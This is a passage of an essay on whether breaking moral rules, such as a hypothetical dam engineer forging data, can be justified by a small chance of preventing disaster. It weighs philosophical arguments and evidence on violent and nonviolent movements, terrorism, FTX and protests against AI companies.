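He argues that anyone who trusts you with an opportunity has put you in a less clear-cut version of this problem. They had some chance of foreseeing whether you would exploit them, and they would not have made the offer if they had foreseen that you would. So you have a reason to be loyal even when betrayal would not hurt your reputation. The reason is stronger the more valuable the opportunity was and the better they understood you when they gave it.

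Suppose the dam's owner had a 10% chance of sensing that the engineer would forge data if things got desperate, and would then have kept her team out. Access raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the risk of losing it lowered that chance by one point on average. Suppose also that there was a one-in-four chance of things getting desperate, and that forging would then raise the chance of success by about one point, for an average gain of a quarter of a point. The valley would have been better off with an engineer who would never forge, unless the owner had less than about a 2.5% chance of sensing that she would.

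By the night she writes the report, though, the owner has already let her in, and a causal decision theorist will say that nothing she writes can change what he decided last spring. Critch replies that she can't be certain where her reasoning is taking place, because it may be happening in the owner's imagination last spring, as he wonders whether to trust her. That is a strong claim to make about an owner who formed his opinion over a cup of coffee. Rejecting this kind of reasoning removes nearly all of Critch's case but leaves a good part of Christiano's, which also rests on reputation and other ordinary effects.

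Much of Critch's practical advice holds even without the theory. Other people can detect character, at least a little, so a causal decision theorist can agree that the engineer, before applying for access, should have made herself someone who wouldn't forge. This works best if her refusal doesn't depend on a calculation. An owner would rather give access to an engineer who finds forgery abhorrent than to one who avoids it because exposure is usually too likely, since the second will forge as soon as she believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody will find out.

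Yudkowsky calls himself a relatively safe person to stand next to while the world ends, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he is sure that no such act would. This assurance depends partly on his calculation of the consequences, so it could fail if he changed his mind.

### Rules of thumb and rule worship

An engineer who has trained herself never to forge may meet a case in which forging would be best. R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, addressed such cases by separating two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, people should mostly follow intuitive rules such as "don't lie". Critical thinking, which looks directly at consequences, is for choosing the rules and settling conflicts between them. On this view, the engineer could be right to have a character that excludes forgery even if forging would have been the right act in a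 particular case. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, calls theories like Hare's "indirect". Under these theories, people deliberate by rules but can still know what the rules are for.

Smart accepted most of this. A man who sees someone drowning has no time to calculate and should jump in. If this happens in 1938 and the person he saves is Hitler, Smart holds that the rescue was wrong. But the man was still justified in trusting his instincts, and others should praise him, because the habit of rescuing people is a good one. A man deciding whether to divorce will exaggerate his own unhappiness and underrate the harm to his children, so he too will probably do better by trusting ordinary morality.

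But Smart thought that even a reliable rule should sometimes be broken. Suppose keeping a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, but a person has worked out the consequences, has perfect faith in the impartiality of the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule would be better this time. Smart called keeping the rule in that case "superstitious rule-worship". He compared the rule to an almanac that gives sailors the right position 99% of the time. Sailors in a hurry should use it, but it would be absurd for a sailor to prefer it to a full calculation they had done and knew to be correct.

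Smart allowed one exception, which matters a great deal in the dam case. If the sailor might have miscalculated, the almanac may be the better guide. If the sailor makes an error 5% of the time, independently of the almanac's errors, the almanac is right about five times in six when the two disagree. So the charge of rule worship applies only to people whose own reasoning is more reliable than the rule. The usual argument for ethical injunctions is also that people's reasoning may be less reliable than the rule, and an engineer who badly wants to build her device is poorly placed to deny that this applies to her.

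She could still question the 99%. That may be how often honesty is best across all the occasions when people might lie, most of which are trivial. In the few cases where a thousand lives are at stake, honesty might be best only 80% of the time. A person whose calculations were right in 90% of such cases should then follow them. But nobody has measured either figure, and it is much easier for her to believe that her case is special than to show it.

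In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart also pointed out that some people can break a rule while the rest keep it. People overlook this possibility when they defend rules by saying it is better for everybody to keep them than for nobody to. The engineer's forgery would work this way, since the owner believes reports because other engineers write honest ones.

### The act nobody will ever discover

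Arguments from reputation weaken as discovery becomes less likely, so philosophers have tested them on acts that stay secret forever. In Smart's example, he promises a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, and nobody else knows about the promise. After his rescue, he could give the money to a hospital, which would do more good with it, without weakening anyone's faith in promises. Smart concluded that he ought to do so. He admitted that in practice he would probably keep the promise, because otherwise he would have to lie every time someone asked what his friend had wanted. He also thought other people would be right to condemn him for breaking the promise if a note in a bottle revealed it.

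The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick similarly concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that an act could be right if done in comparative secrecy and wrong if done openly. He argued that a single traveller need not stay off a bridge just because an army would break it by marching across. He even thought that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret, since it would do harm if widely believed.

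However, he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that such an exception would do no harm on the whole, and that concealment usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth. He also noticed that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse a lie by saying that few others would tell it, because others in the same position would reason the same way. More than a century later, Christiano made a similar point about people who resemble him.

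In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick and applied his view to a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation, without anyone suspecting, and use the organs to save four others. They accept that killing the patient would be right in those circumstances, but they would not recommend it to anyone. They attribute the revulsion most people feel to the fact that the killing is right only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic, quotes the passage at length in *Singer and the Noble Lie*.

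Critics object that this divides people into those who know the real morality and those who must not know it. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Singer replied, in an interview that Caplan reprinted in *Singer’s Noble Lie Revisited*, that the colonial belief in one nation's superior wisdom is objectionable but not essential to the doctrine. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) answered de Lazari-Radek and Singer by defending the requirement that moral rules be fit for people to acknowledge and teach openly. Cholbi objects that a moral theory can't justify the burdens it places on people unless they can examine the whole theory. The families below the dam would bear the risk of the forgery without being able to ask about it.

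A consequentialist can reply that these objections assume, without proving it, that something besides consequences matters. Another reply is more useful for judging the chance of success, which is that perfect secrecy is itself unlikely. Christiano points out that an act is undetectable only if nobody can observe it, nobody can read the intention beforehand, and nobody knows enough about how the agent thinks to guess. At the dam, an instrument may keep the original readings, a colleague may remember a different number, or the device's maker may ask for the raw data. If there are six such ways to be discovered, each with an independent 3% risk, the total chance of discovery is about 17%.

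That reply can be taken too far. On the earlier figures, the forgery needs only a risk of discovery below about one in ten, and some forgers manage that. Sidgwick conceded that secret crimes evade social penalties as well as legal ones. The interviewer suggested to Singer that successful noble lies stay hidden, and later asked him for a historical example of one. Singer could not think of one on the spot, though he was sure there were some.

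A forgery that is never discovered can also do harm, because the engineer's colleagues will go on using her false readings. With no risk of discovery and no other drawback, the forgery would raise the dam's overall chance from 10% to 11%. But if the false readings mislead the specialists enough to cut their chance against ordinary faults from 10% to 9%, the overall chance is 10.02%, barely higher than without the forgery. She could protect the repair by telling the specialists the truth, but that would mean revealing the forgery to them.

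### Integrity as standing by one's commitments

Williams used "integrity" in a different sense, which doesn't depend on whether anyone finds out. In his half of the 1973 book, he described two men. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. He is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself.

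A utilitarian will think it fairly obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but he objected to how the answer is reached. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, quotes his remark that consequentialism is "basically indifferent" between what a person does and what results from it, even through other people's acts. George's opposition to such weapons becomes one preference to weigh among everyone else's. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the objection is that someone who thinks their own commitments are no more important than other people's doesn't really have commitments.

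Utilitarians sometimes try to avoid the conflict by citing remote effects, such as George's later misery or the precedent Jim would set. Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from the essay, argues that this does not work. His point extends to much of what Yudkowsky and Christiano say about trust. An engineer who refuses to forge because the owner might lock the tunnels would lose that reason if the locks broke. An engineer who has spent thirty years trying to measure things honestly may refuse because forging would contradict her life's work, a reason that doesn't depend on the locks.

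Integrity of this kind does not particularly protect the thousand people in the valley below the dam. An engineer whose deepest commitment was to them might honor it by forging the data. If the forgery really would raise their chance of survival, they could fairly ask why they should die for the sake of her working life. Williams did not claim that a person's commitments always take priority, and he gave no rule for when they should.

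### When the trust has already gone

Suppose the owner has caught another member of the team forging data and no longer believes any of them. The engineer has less to lose by forging a report, but also less to gain, because he won't believe it. She can jam the sluice gate open at night whether or not he believes her. So a collapse of trust weakens both the case for lying and the case against it, but it mainly removes an objection to sabotage.

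People rarely all lose trust in someone at once, so the specialists, the people in the valley and the owners of other dams may still believe her. Under Christiano's rule, she imagines that all of them know what she is like, so one man's bad opinion makes only a small difference to the result. The difference could be larger for Smart and Sidgwick, because a lie does little to weaken general confidence where none is left. They would have to work out the remaining harms case by case, with the usual warning about bias.

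Some people's trust may not be worth keeping. Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, tested Christiano's rule on a household hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If the neighbours knew, they would be bitterly disappointed, and under the rule their disappointment seems to count against hiding her. Christiano had replied that the household need only imagine people knowing that it would behave subversively *if* its views were drastically opposed to theirs, not that it is actually full of dissidents. Hoffman answered that even this was dangerous to have known about oneself under the Nazis, and that the neighbours' disappointment should morally count for little or nothing. He suspected that the solution was to separate the parts of a relationship in which people cooperate from those in which they are adversaries. An owner who merely declines to pay for an unproven device is still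 cooperating. If he were hiding the fault to collect the insurance, the engineer would have much less obligation to keep his trust, though she would still need the specialists' trust.

Critch would want the engineer to stay trustworthy even towards people who don't trust her. In his version of the puzzle with transparent boxes, the person who does best would take only box A even if she saw that it was empty, because the predictor then can't consistently leave it empty. Similarly, an owner who keeps the engineer out because he expects her to cheat may change his mind if she plainly wouldn't. But if he keeps everybody out because his insurer told him to, he isn't predicting anything about her, so the argument doesn't bear on whether she should stay trustworthy.

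Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on trust. He grants that there might be something to discuss if breaking one's ethics would really save the world, but asks why anyone would do it for a plan that will fail anyway: "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" This works against plans with no real chance of success. In the desperate case at the dam, the forgery would probably achieve nothing, but on the original figures it would save about ten lives on average, and the argument doesn't settle whether that is enough to justify it.

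The owner's distrust changes very little for an engineer with integrity in Williams's sense. If she cares about honest measurement, she has as much reason to record the true reading when nobody will believe it as she did when the owner was waiting for her call.

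## What happened when movements and individuals broke the rules

If the arguments about trust and biased judgement are right, people who break rules for a good cause will usually gain less than they expect. Political scientists have counted how often rebels and terrorists got what they wanted, and psychologists have tested how the public reacts to protesters who go too far, but nobody has a record of forged dam reports to check this against. The kind of rule-breaking they studied matters, because shooting soldiers, blocking a motorway and sitting at a segregated lunch counter until the police come are all illegal but have had very different results.

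### Armed and unarmed campaigns

The best-known comparison is *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan looked at 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its goal through its own activities within a year of its peak. The Greek resistance to the Nazis was not a full success by this definition, because the Allied victory drove the Germans out.

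Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 and found nearly the same gap, but also found that both success rates had recently fallen sharply.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | about 53% | about 26% |
| 1900–2019 | about 51% | about 26% |
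| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the gap mainly by how many people take part. Far more people will join a strike or boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied movement is more likely to win over officials and soldiers. The recent decline fits this explanation, since the average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of a country's population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth also thinks recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which do more to disrupt a government.

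In East Timor, an armed movement fought the Indonesian invasion of 1975 from the mountains. By 1980 the Indonesian army had crushed most of it and nearly a third of the population was dead. From 1988 a network of activists organised peaceful protests instead. When Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred protesters in 1991, a British cameraman filmed it and the pictures caused outrage abroad. In a referendum in 1999, almost 80% voted for independence. This was not a pure test of peaceful methods, because some guerrillas kept their weapons until the end and an economic crisis had helped to bring down Indonesia's president the year before the vote.

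Secession is an exception to the pattern. None of the nonviolent secession campaigns in the original data succeeded, compared with four of the 41 violent ones.

One criticism of these figures is that "violent" nearly always means war. A main source for the violent cases was a database of conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims* (2025), a blog post that draws on a book by Ben Case, argues that the data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle, not violent tactics with nonviolent ones. A movement that marched peacefully for a year and burned down a few police stations could be counted as nonviolent. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a newer version of the data, reports that such incidental violence has become more common.

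Riots may even have helped some of these movements. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) found that riots in non-democracies were associated with later political liberalisation. One of their examples is the Egyptian revolution of 2011, in which crowds attacked police stations. So the large datasets are good evidence against starting a civil war, but they can't show how a riot, let alone a single firebomb, would affect a mostly peaceful movement.

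Another complaint is that the list may leave out failures. Historians tend to record campaigns that grew large, and a peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first week may appear in no book. If a list had 100 nonviolent campaigns with 51 successes but had missed 50 failures, the true success rate would be 34%. Chenoweth and Stephan admit the problem and asked experts for missing cases, but they point out that many armed groups also failed too early to be counted. Nobody knows which kind of early failure is more likely to go unrecorded, so it is unclear whether the two gaps cancel out. The estimated advantage of nonviolence also depends on which other conditions the statistical model takes into account. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021), which is sympathetic to nonviolent action, treats one critic's doubts about the dataset as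 a useful way to learn about its strengths and weaknesses.

Hopeless causes may choose violence, and this is the most serious difficulty for anyone thinking about long shots. A group that can't get a thousand people to march may take up arms because it has no other way to be noticed. Suppose that promising causes succeed 60% of the time and hopeless ones 10%, whatever methods they use. If 80% of peaceful campaigns are promising but only 30% of armed ones are, peaceful campaigns will succeed 50% of the time and armed ones 25%. These are almost exactly the rates in the table, even though violence has no effect on success in this example.

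Chenoweth and Stephan tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of government, its strength and how harshly it repressed people. They also compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in the same country. This helps, but they could not measure how many people would have joined an armed group's cause if it had organised strikes instead.

A high average failure rate also doesn't rule out success in a particular case. Even if nine out of ten forgeries like the engineer's had failed, hers might still succeed. But to expect that, she would need evidence about her own case that the nine failed forgers lacked. A strong feeling that the cause was urgent wouldn't count, since they presumably had that too.

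### Terrorism

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together, the groups had 42 policy aims, such as expelling an army or setting up an Islamic state, and achieved three of them (7%). Hezbollah achieved two when it drove foreign peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third when they won control of part of Sri Lanka for a time.

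Abrahms used a lenient test of success. He counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with results that something else, such as a peace process, might have produced. He also did not count it against a group when retaliation left it worse off. Adding four aims on which groups made limited progress raises the rate to 17%. By comparison, a leading study found that economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation, work 34% of the time.

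Groups that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets achieved three of their 14 aims, while groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28. Abrahms argues that this is because people judge attackers' goals by what the attacks do. A group may kill civilians to win a border province, but the victims' government concludes that the group wants to destroy their whole society, and sees no point in offering it the province.

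Selection is a problem here too, because the list included only groups still active in 2001 and so left out any that had won and disbanded earlier. Many of the aims were also close to impossible. None of the 22 campaigns to transform or destroy a society succeeded, but three of the eight over territory did. Abrahms also counted only policy changes as successes, though he accepts that terrorism often brings attention. Eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics, the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak.

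Even so, zero out of 28 is a very poor record. Someone who plans to attack civilians because they think nothing else will work has to explain why their attack would succeed when those 28 failed.

### Riots, marches and votes

Black Americans' protests in the 1960s are a closer comparison to what most activists consider than wars or terrorist campaigns are, because peaceful and violent protests took place in the same country, over the same grievances, within a few years of each other.

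*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared counties near these protests with similar counties further away. A county counted as near if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests had happened within 100 miles in the two years before an election. Nearby nonviolent protests raised the presidential vote share of the Democrats, by then the party more closely aligned with civil rights, by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In mostly white counties, nearby protests in which the protesters used violence lowered that share by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

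Riots don't happen at random, so the counties near them might have been turning away from the Democrats anyway. To account for this, Wasow used rainfall to predict where violence broke out after the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, when there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, but a wet week in April shouldn't otherwise affect a vote in November. He estimated that the violence lost the Democrats between 5.6 and 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain in the days before the murder, or later in April, had no detectable relation to the vote, as one would expect if the riots were responsible.

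He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without those riots. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Simpler comparisons of counties in 1968 put the loss at under 2 points, and Wasow used a similar figure in the simulation. The rainfall estimates are three or four times as large, and they rest on less evidence than the number of counties suggests, because neighbouring counties have the same weather.

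The difference seems to have come through the news. When police or mobs attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers wrote about civil rights. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. During riots, newspapers wrote about the rioting itself, and by August 1967 about 41% of Americans named crime, disorder or something similar as the main problem. The movement's leaders chose Selma, Alabama, for their voting rights protests partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery, and they often marched in the morning so that the film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

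Many of the peaceful protesters were breaking the law, so Wasow's results don't support a general rule against breaking it. The sit-ins were open and nonviolent, and participants accepted arrest. The sit-ins gained support that the riots then lost.

But the riots also had some successes. Wasow cites research finding that they led to more welfare spending in certain conditions, and that the sense of crisis persuaded white politicians and businessmen to back affirmative action. A study of a riot in Los Angeles found that voters there became more willing to support some education measures afterward. Both sets of findings can be true, since a riot might bring money to a city even if it contributes to a national election loss. Ryan Enos, who worked on the Los Angeles study, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be careful about applying lessons from the 1960s to the present,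 because racial politics have changed and the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones.

### Disruption and moderate allies

Most protesters who block roads or throw soup at paintings aren't violent towards anyone, but they annoy people. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on how such tactics affect support for a movement. Participants read about protests for causes such as animal rights, or against abortion or Donald Trump. They supported a movement less when its members blocked a highway or vandalised property than when they protested mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. The main reason was that they no longer saw the protesters as people like themselves. The dilemma is that the same tactics are good at getting attention.

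Two years later Feinberg and Willer, with Brent Simpson, found that extreme tactics could help a movement's moderates. They ran two online experiments involving 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Everyone read about a moderate group, and some also read about a group from the movement's extreme wing, which social scientists call its "radical flank". When the radicals destroyed property or used violence, people gave more support to the moderates, who looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

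A British study found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from about 50% to 53%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the protest, and a United Nations climate summit opened the same week, so the protest may not account for the whole increase.

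These results are compatible, because extreme tactics can make the people who use them less popular and moderates in the same movement more popular. Whether the cause gains overall depends on which group has more influence and whether the public can tell them apart. For example, if angry villagers occupied the dam's control room, the owner might find the repair team easier to deal with, but only if he believed the team hadn't sent them. The engineer can't expect this benefit from a forgery, because she belongs to the team and the owner would hold the whole team responsible.

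All three studies measured what people say in surveys, which can differ from what governments or companies do. For example, a strike can win a pay rise that most of the public opposes. None of the studies looked at secret acts, which influence opinion only if somebody finds out.

### FTX

The best recent comparison for the engineer's forgery is the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away.

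FTX told its customers that their deposits belonged to them, but it let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, take billions of dollars of their money. Alameda spent it on investments, property, political donations and repayments to its own lenders. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and the lenders wanted reassurance, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, drew up seven versions of its accounts. She later testified that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX's customers, and that she sent it to a lender.

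In November 2022 FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at 8 billion dollars for customers, 1.7 billion for investors and 1.3 billion for lenders.

FTX's administrators recovered enough to pay most customers more than their accounts were worth when it went bankrupt, though customers who had held bitcoin missed a large rise in its price. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the customers had therefore lost nothing. The judge rejected this argument, saying that a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence.

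The causes he supported also suffered. The FTX Future Fund, his charity for reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, had promised about 160 million dollars by September 2022. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of its grants. Some organisations had already hired people because they expected that money. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, later agreed to return about 27 million dollars. The movement also had to explain for years why its most famous donor was a criminal. Even if every promised grant had gone to a good project, the grants would have totalled about a fiftieth of what the customers were missing.

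It is hard to know how much Bankman-Fried's good causes motivated the fraud. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that view. That suggests he committed the fraud partly because he thought the ends justified it. But soon after the collapse he told a Vox journalist that his talk about ethics had been largely, though not entirely, a front. At his trial he said he had made mistakes and had not meant to steal. The judge thought he knew his conduct was criminal and had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

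If he was sincere, the case is a good example of what Yudkowsky calls corrupted hardware, because his plan to help the world also made him rich, famous and powerful. If he wasn't, it mainly shows how easily a fraudster can pretend to serve a good cause. Either way, the customers lost access to their money. The case is weak evidence about how often such frauds succeed, since it is only one example and people know about it because it failed.

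### The attack on Sam Altman's house

In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Critics then repeated an old accusation more loudly, that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would have to approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky (2026) replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the belief doesn't require approving of the attacks, because they can't work.

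His reasons are more specific than those he gave in 2022. He believes only a worldwide ban on building superintelligence can prevent a disaster, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in other countries too. Removing one person or company does not produce a ban. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If a government ruined one AI company, other companies would buy the chips it used. He thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everybody's death slightly, unlike closing one coal-fired power station, which makes the world slightly less warm.

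Desperation doesn't change any of this. He writes that a parent whose child has cancer might be willing to do anything, but killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, no matter how certain the diagnosis is.

In terms of the dam calculation, he is arguing that *G*, the gain in the favourable scenario, is close to zero. If it is, the act fails the test however likely that scenario is and however small the harm in other scenarios. The engineer's forgery could at least have saved the valley if she was right about the fault. Attacking one executive is more like breaking one of the twenty pumps that fill the reservoir when the owner can replace it the same week.

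Several commenters on the essay thought he had dismissed delay too quickly. One wrote that if Google was winning the race, closing its AI laboratory might give the world extra months to pass laws or make progress on safety. That is possible, but the gain is smaller than it looks. If the leading company would build a superintelligence in 24 months and its closest rival in 27, stopping the leader for good would gain three months, and stopping any other company would gain nothing. Another commenter replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for a worldwide ban, but political violence makes it harder to build one. A lawful campaign against a data centre could therefore be worthwhile even if a firebomb that caused the same delay was not.

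Another commenter suggested that terrorism could also make a pause more likely by drawing attention to the cause and frightening people into changing their behaviour. Abrahms's results count against this. Terrorists often get attention, but none of the groups in his study that mainly attacked civilians turned it into a policy change.

#### Does belief in doom imply violence?

Yudkowsky says some of his critics reason backwards, arguing that AI can't really be capable of killing everyone because, if it were, somebody could use that to justify violence. He is right that this is a bad argument, because whether a superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't depend on what people might do if they believed it was.

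A better version of the criticism is about what believers in the danger ought to do, whether or not they are right about it. If they think a thousand lives would justify a forgery, surely eight billion would justify much more. Yudkowsky answers that the stakes matter only if an act has some way of helping. He compares the fear of AI to the fear of nuclear war after 1945. Many people then expected the spread of nuclear weapons to kill their families, but they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines. They built an international system to slow the spread, with help from both the United States and the Soviet Union.

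Some critics also say he has already called for violence. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that governments should enforce a treaty this way if diplomacy had failed. In the 2026 essay, he says that the force of law is different from other violence because people can predict and avoid it, and that the law is the only thing Altman should have to fear if he builds a superintelligence.

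Two commenters questioned whether that line separates governments from everyone else. One, who lives in Russia, wrote that governments there make laws everyone is bound to break, so that officials can punish anyone they like. The other pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought the king in the name of rules he was breaking. These are fair objections to the general theory, but they matter less to the attack on Altman, because no law or shared rule gave him a way to foresee or avoid it.

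Yudkowsky also points out that some supporters of faster AI development had been taunting his side for not being violent. He argues that they would hardly do so if they thought violence would hurt them. The taunts are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people post taunts without much thought about strategy. One commenter told him that a post he had quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

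#### The dispute about history

Yudkowsky writes that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones, especially in countries with working police. He doesn't name a source, and several commenters asked for one.

One commenter offered counterexamples. American revolutionaries fought a war and won, and the Bolsheviks took power by force. Former members of the Weathermen, who bombed buildings in the United States in the 1970s, later got good university jobs. The commenter also argued that the record is biased, because violent movements that win write the history and tend to hide or excuse what they did. Others replied that a professorship for a former bomber isn't a victory for the cause, and that neither colonial America nor Russia in 1917 had the kind of policing Yudkowsky meant.

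That condition rules out many of the best counterexamples, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether he added it for that reason. But the condition suits an attack on an AI company in San Francisco, which has a working police force. Wasow's evidence also comes from a country with working police, and it mostly supports Yudkowsky.

A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. He had found no good evidence on whether a mostly peaceful movement does better or worse if a few of its members turn violent. Another commenter doubted even these conclusions, since few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. So the history supports a strong presumption against attacks like the one on Altman's house, but it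 is much less clear how much a single attack harms the peaceful people on the same side.

Some readers worried instead that objecting to terrorism because it wouldn't work implied it would be all right if it did. Yudkowsky said he had not meant that, and referred them to his 2008 essay on ends and means.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

Groups that protest against AI companies disagree about breaking the law. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes how the founders of Stop AI left Pause AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Pause AI rejects illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore of Pause AI. By 2025, one of the founders, Guido Reichstadter, had been arrested for barricading OpenAI's offices, as Wilkins reported in Futurism during Reichstadter's hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic. That December he went to jail for allegedly ignoring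 a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes Stop AI's claim that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate towards a common goal". The condition about size is important. The average nonviolent campaign since 2010 has involved 1.3% of its country's population, which in the United States would be more than four million people, and most of those campaigns failed. Chenoweth and Stephan's success rates describe mass movements, so a small group can't assume they apply to it just because it is peaceful.

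The protests grew more frequent in late 2026. On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters, according to Pho (2026) in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that the crowd included AI researchers and local people.

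Four days later a 22-year-old who goes by Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. His main demand was that Anthropic stop work on AI that improves itself. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists others, including that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Callender set eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end the strike. One was a warning from the company that AI might kill everyone. Offering eight ways to end the strike makes success more likely than insisting on all of them, and a public warning would be a much smaller concession for Anthropic than giving up its business.

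He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day without food. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, used the strike to ask whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures, and saw a gap between how urgent its members say the danger is and how willing they are to take them. People who think a drastic act won't help have no reason to do it, however frightened they are, though the critics Yudkowsky describes would take the gap as a sign that the members don't believe what they say.

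A post about an earlier strike, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, argued that a hunger strike can work either by forcing the company to act or by getting the public's attention. The writer ruled out the first and thought the second very unlikely, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue. By the end of 2026 several news outlets were following Callender's strike, so the prediction about attention no longer looks safe. No survey has measured whether readers became more worried about AI or only more worried about him.

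Even if a hunger strike and a firebomb are both unlikely to change what a company does, they are very different because a hunger strike endangers mainly the person who undertakes it. A blockade falls between them because it burdens employees and passers-by who haven't agreed to it. People in a blockade or a hunger strike act in public, so friends who think the protest is a mistake can tell them while there is still time to stop, which nobody could do for a person who was secretly planning to attack a house.

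## Whether a very small chance of success can justify a serious wrong

Suppose that forging the data would make the dam slightly more likely to hold, even after the engineer has allowed for the risk of discovery, lost trust and her own bias. Whether she may forge the data is then a moral question, and an awkward one because the forgery will almost certainly achieve nothing.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argued that people should adopt strategies that break moral rules if these offer "say, +1e-5 odds of success", meaning an extra 1-in-100,000 chance. The commenter wrote that "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try", and argued that dignity exists only in human minds, so it won't matter if none are left.

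About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average. If ten trillion people could live in the future, counting them adds another 100 million. At the dam, with a thousand people below it, the same increase in the chance of survival would save a hundredth of a life on average.

Another commenter asked whether the reader meant log odds. If so, the gain is much smaller. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival, adding 1e-5 to the base-2 log odds would save about 550 lives on average. The argument is strongest if 1e-5 is an increase in probability.

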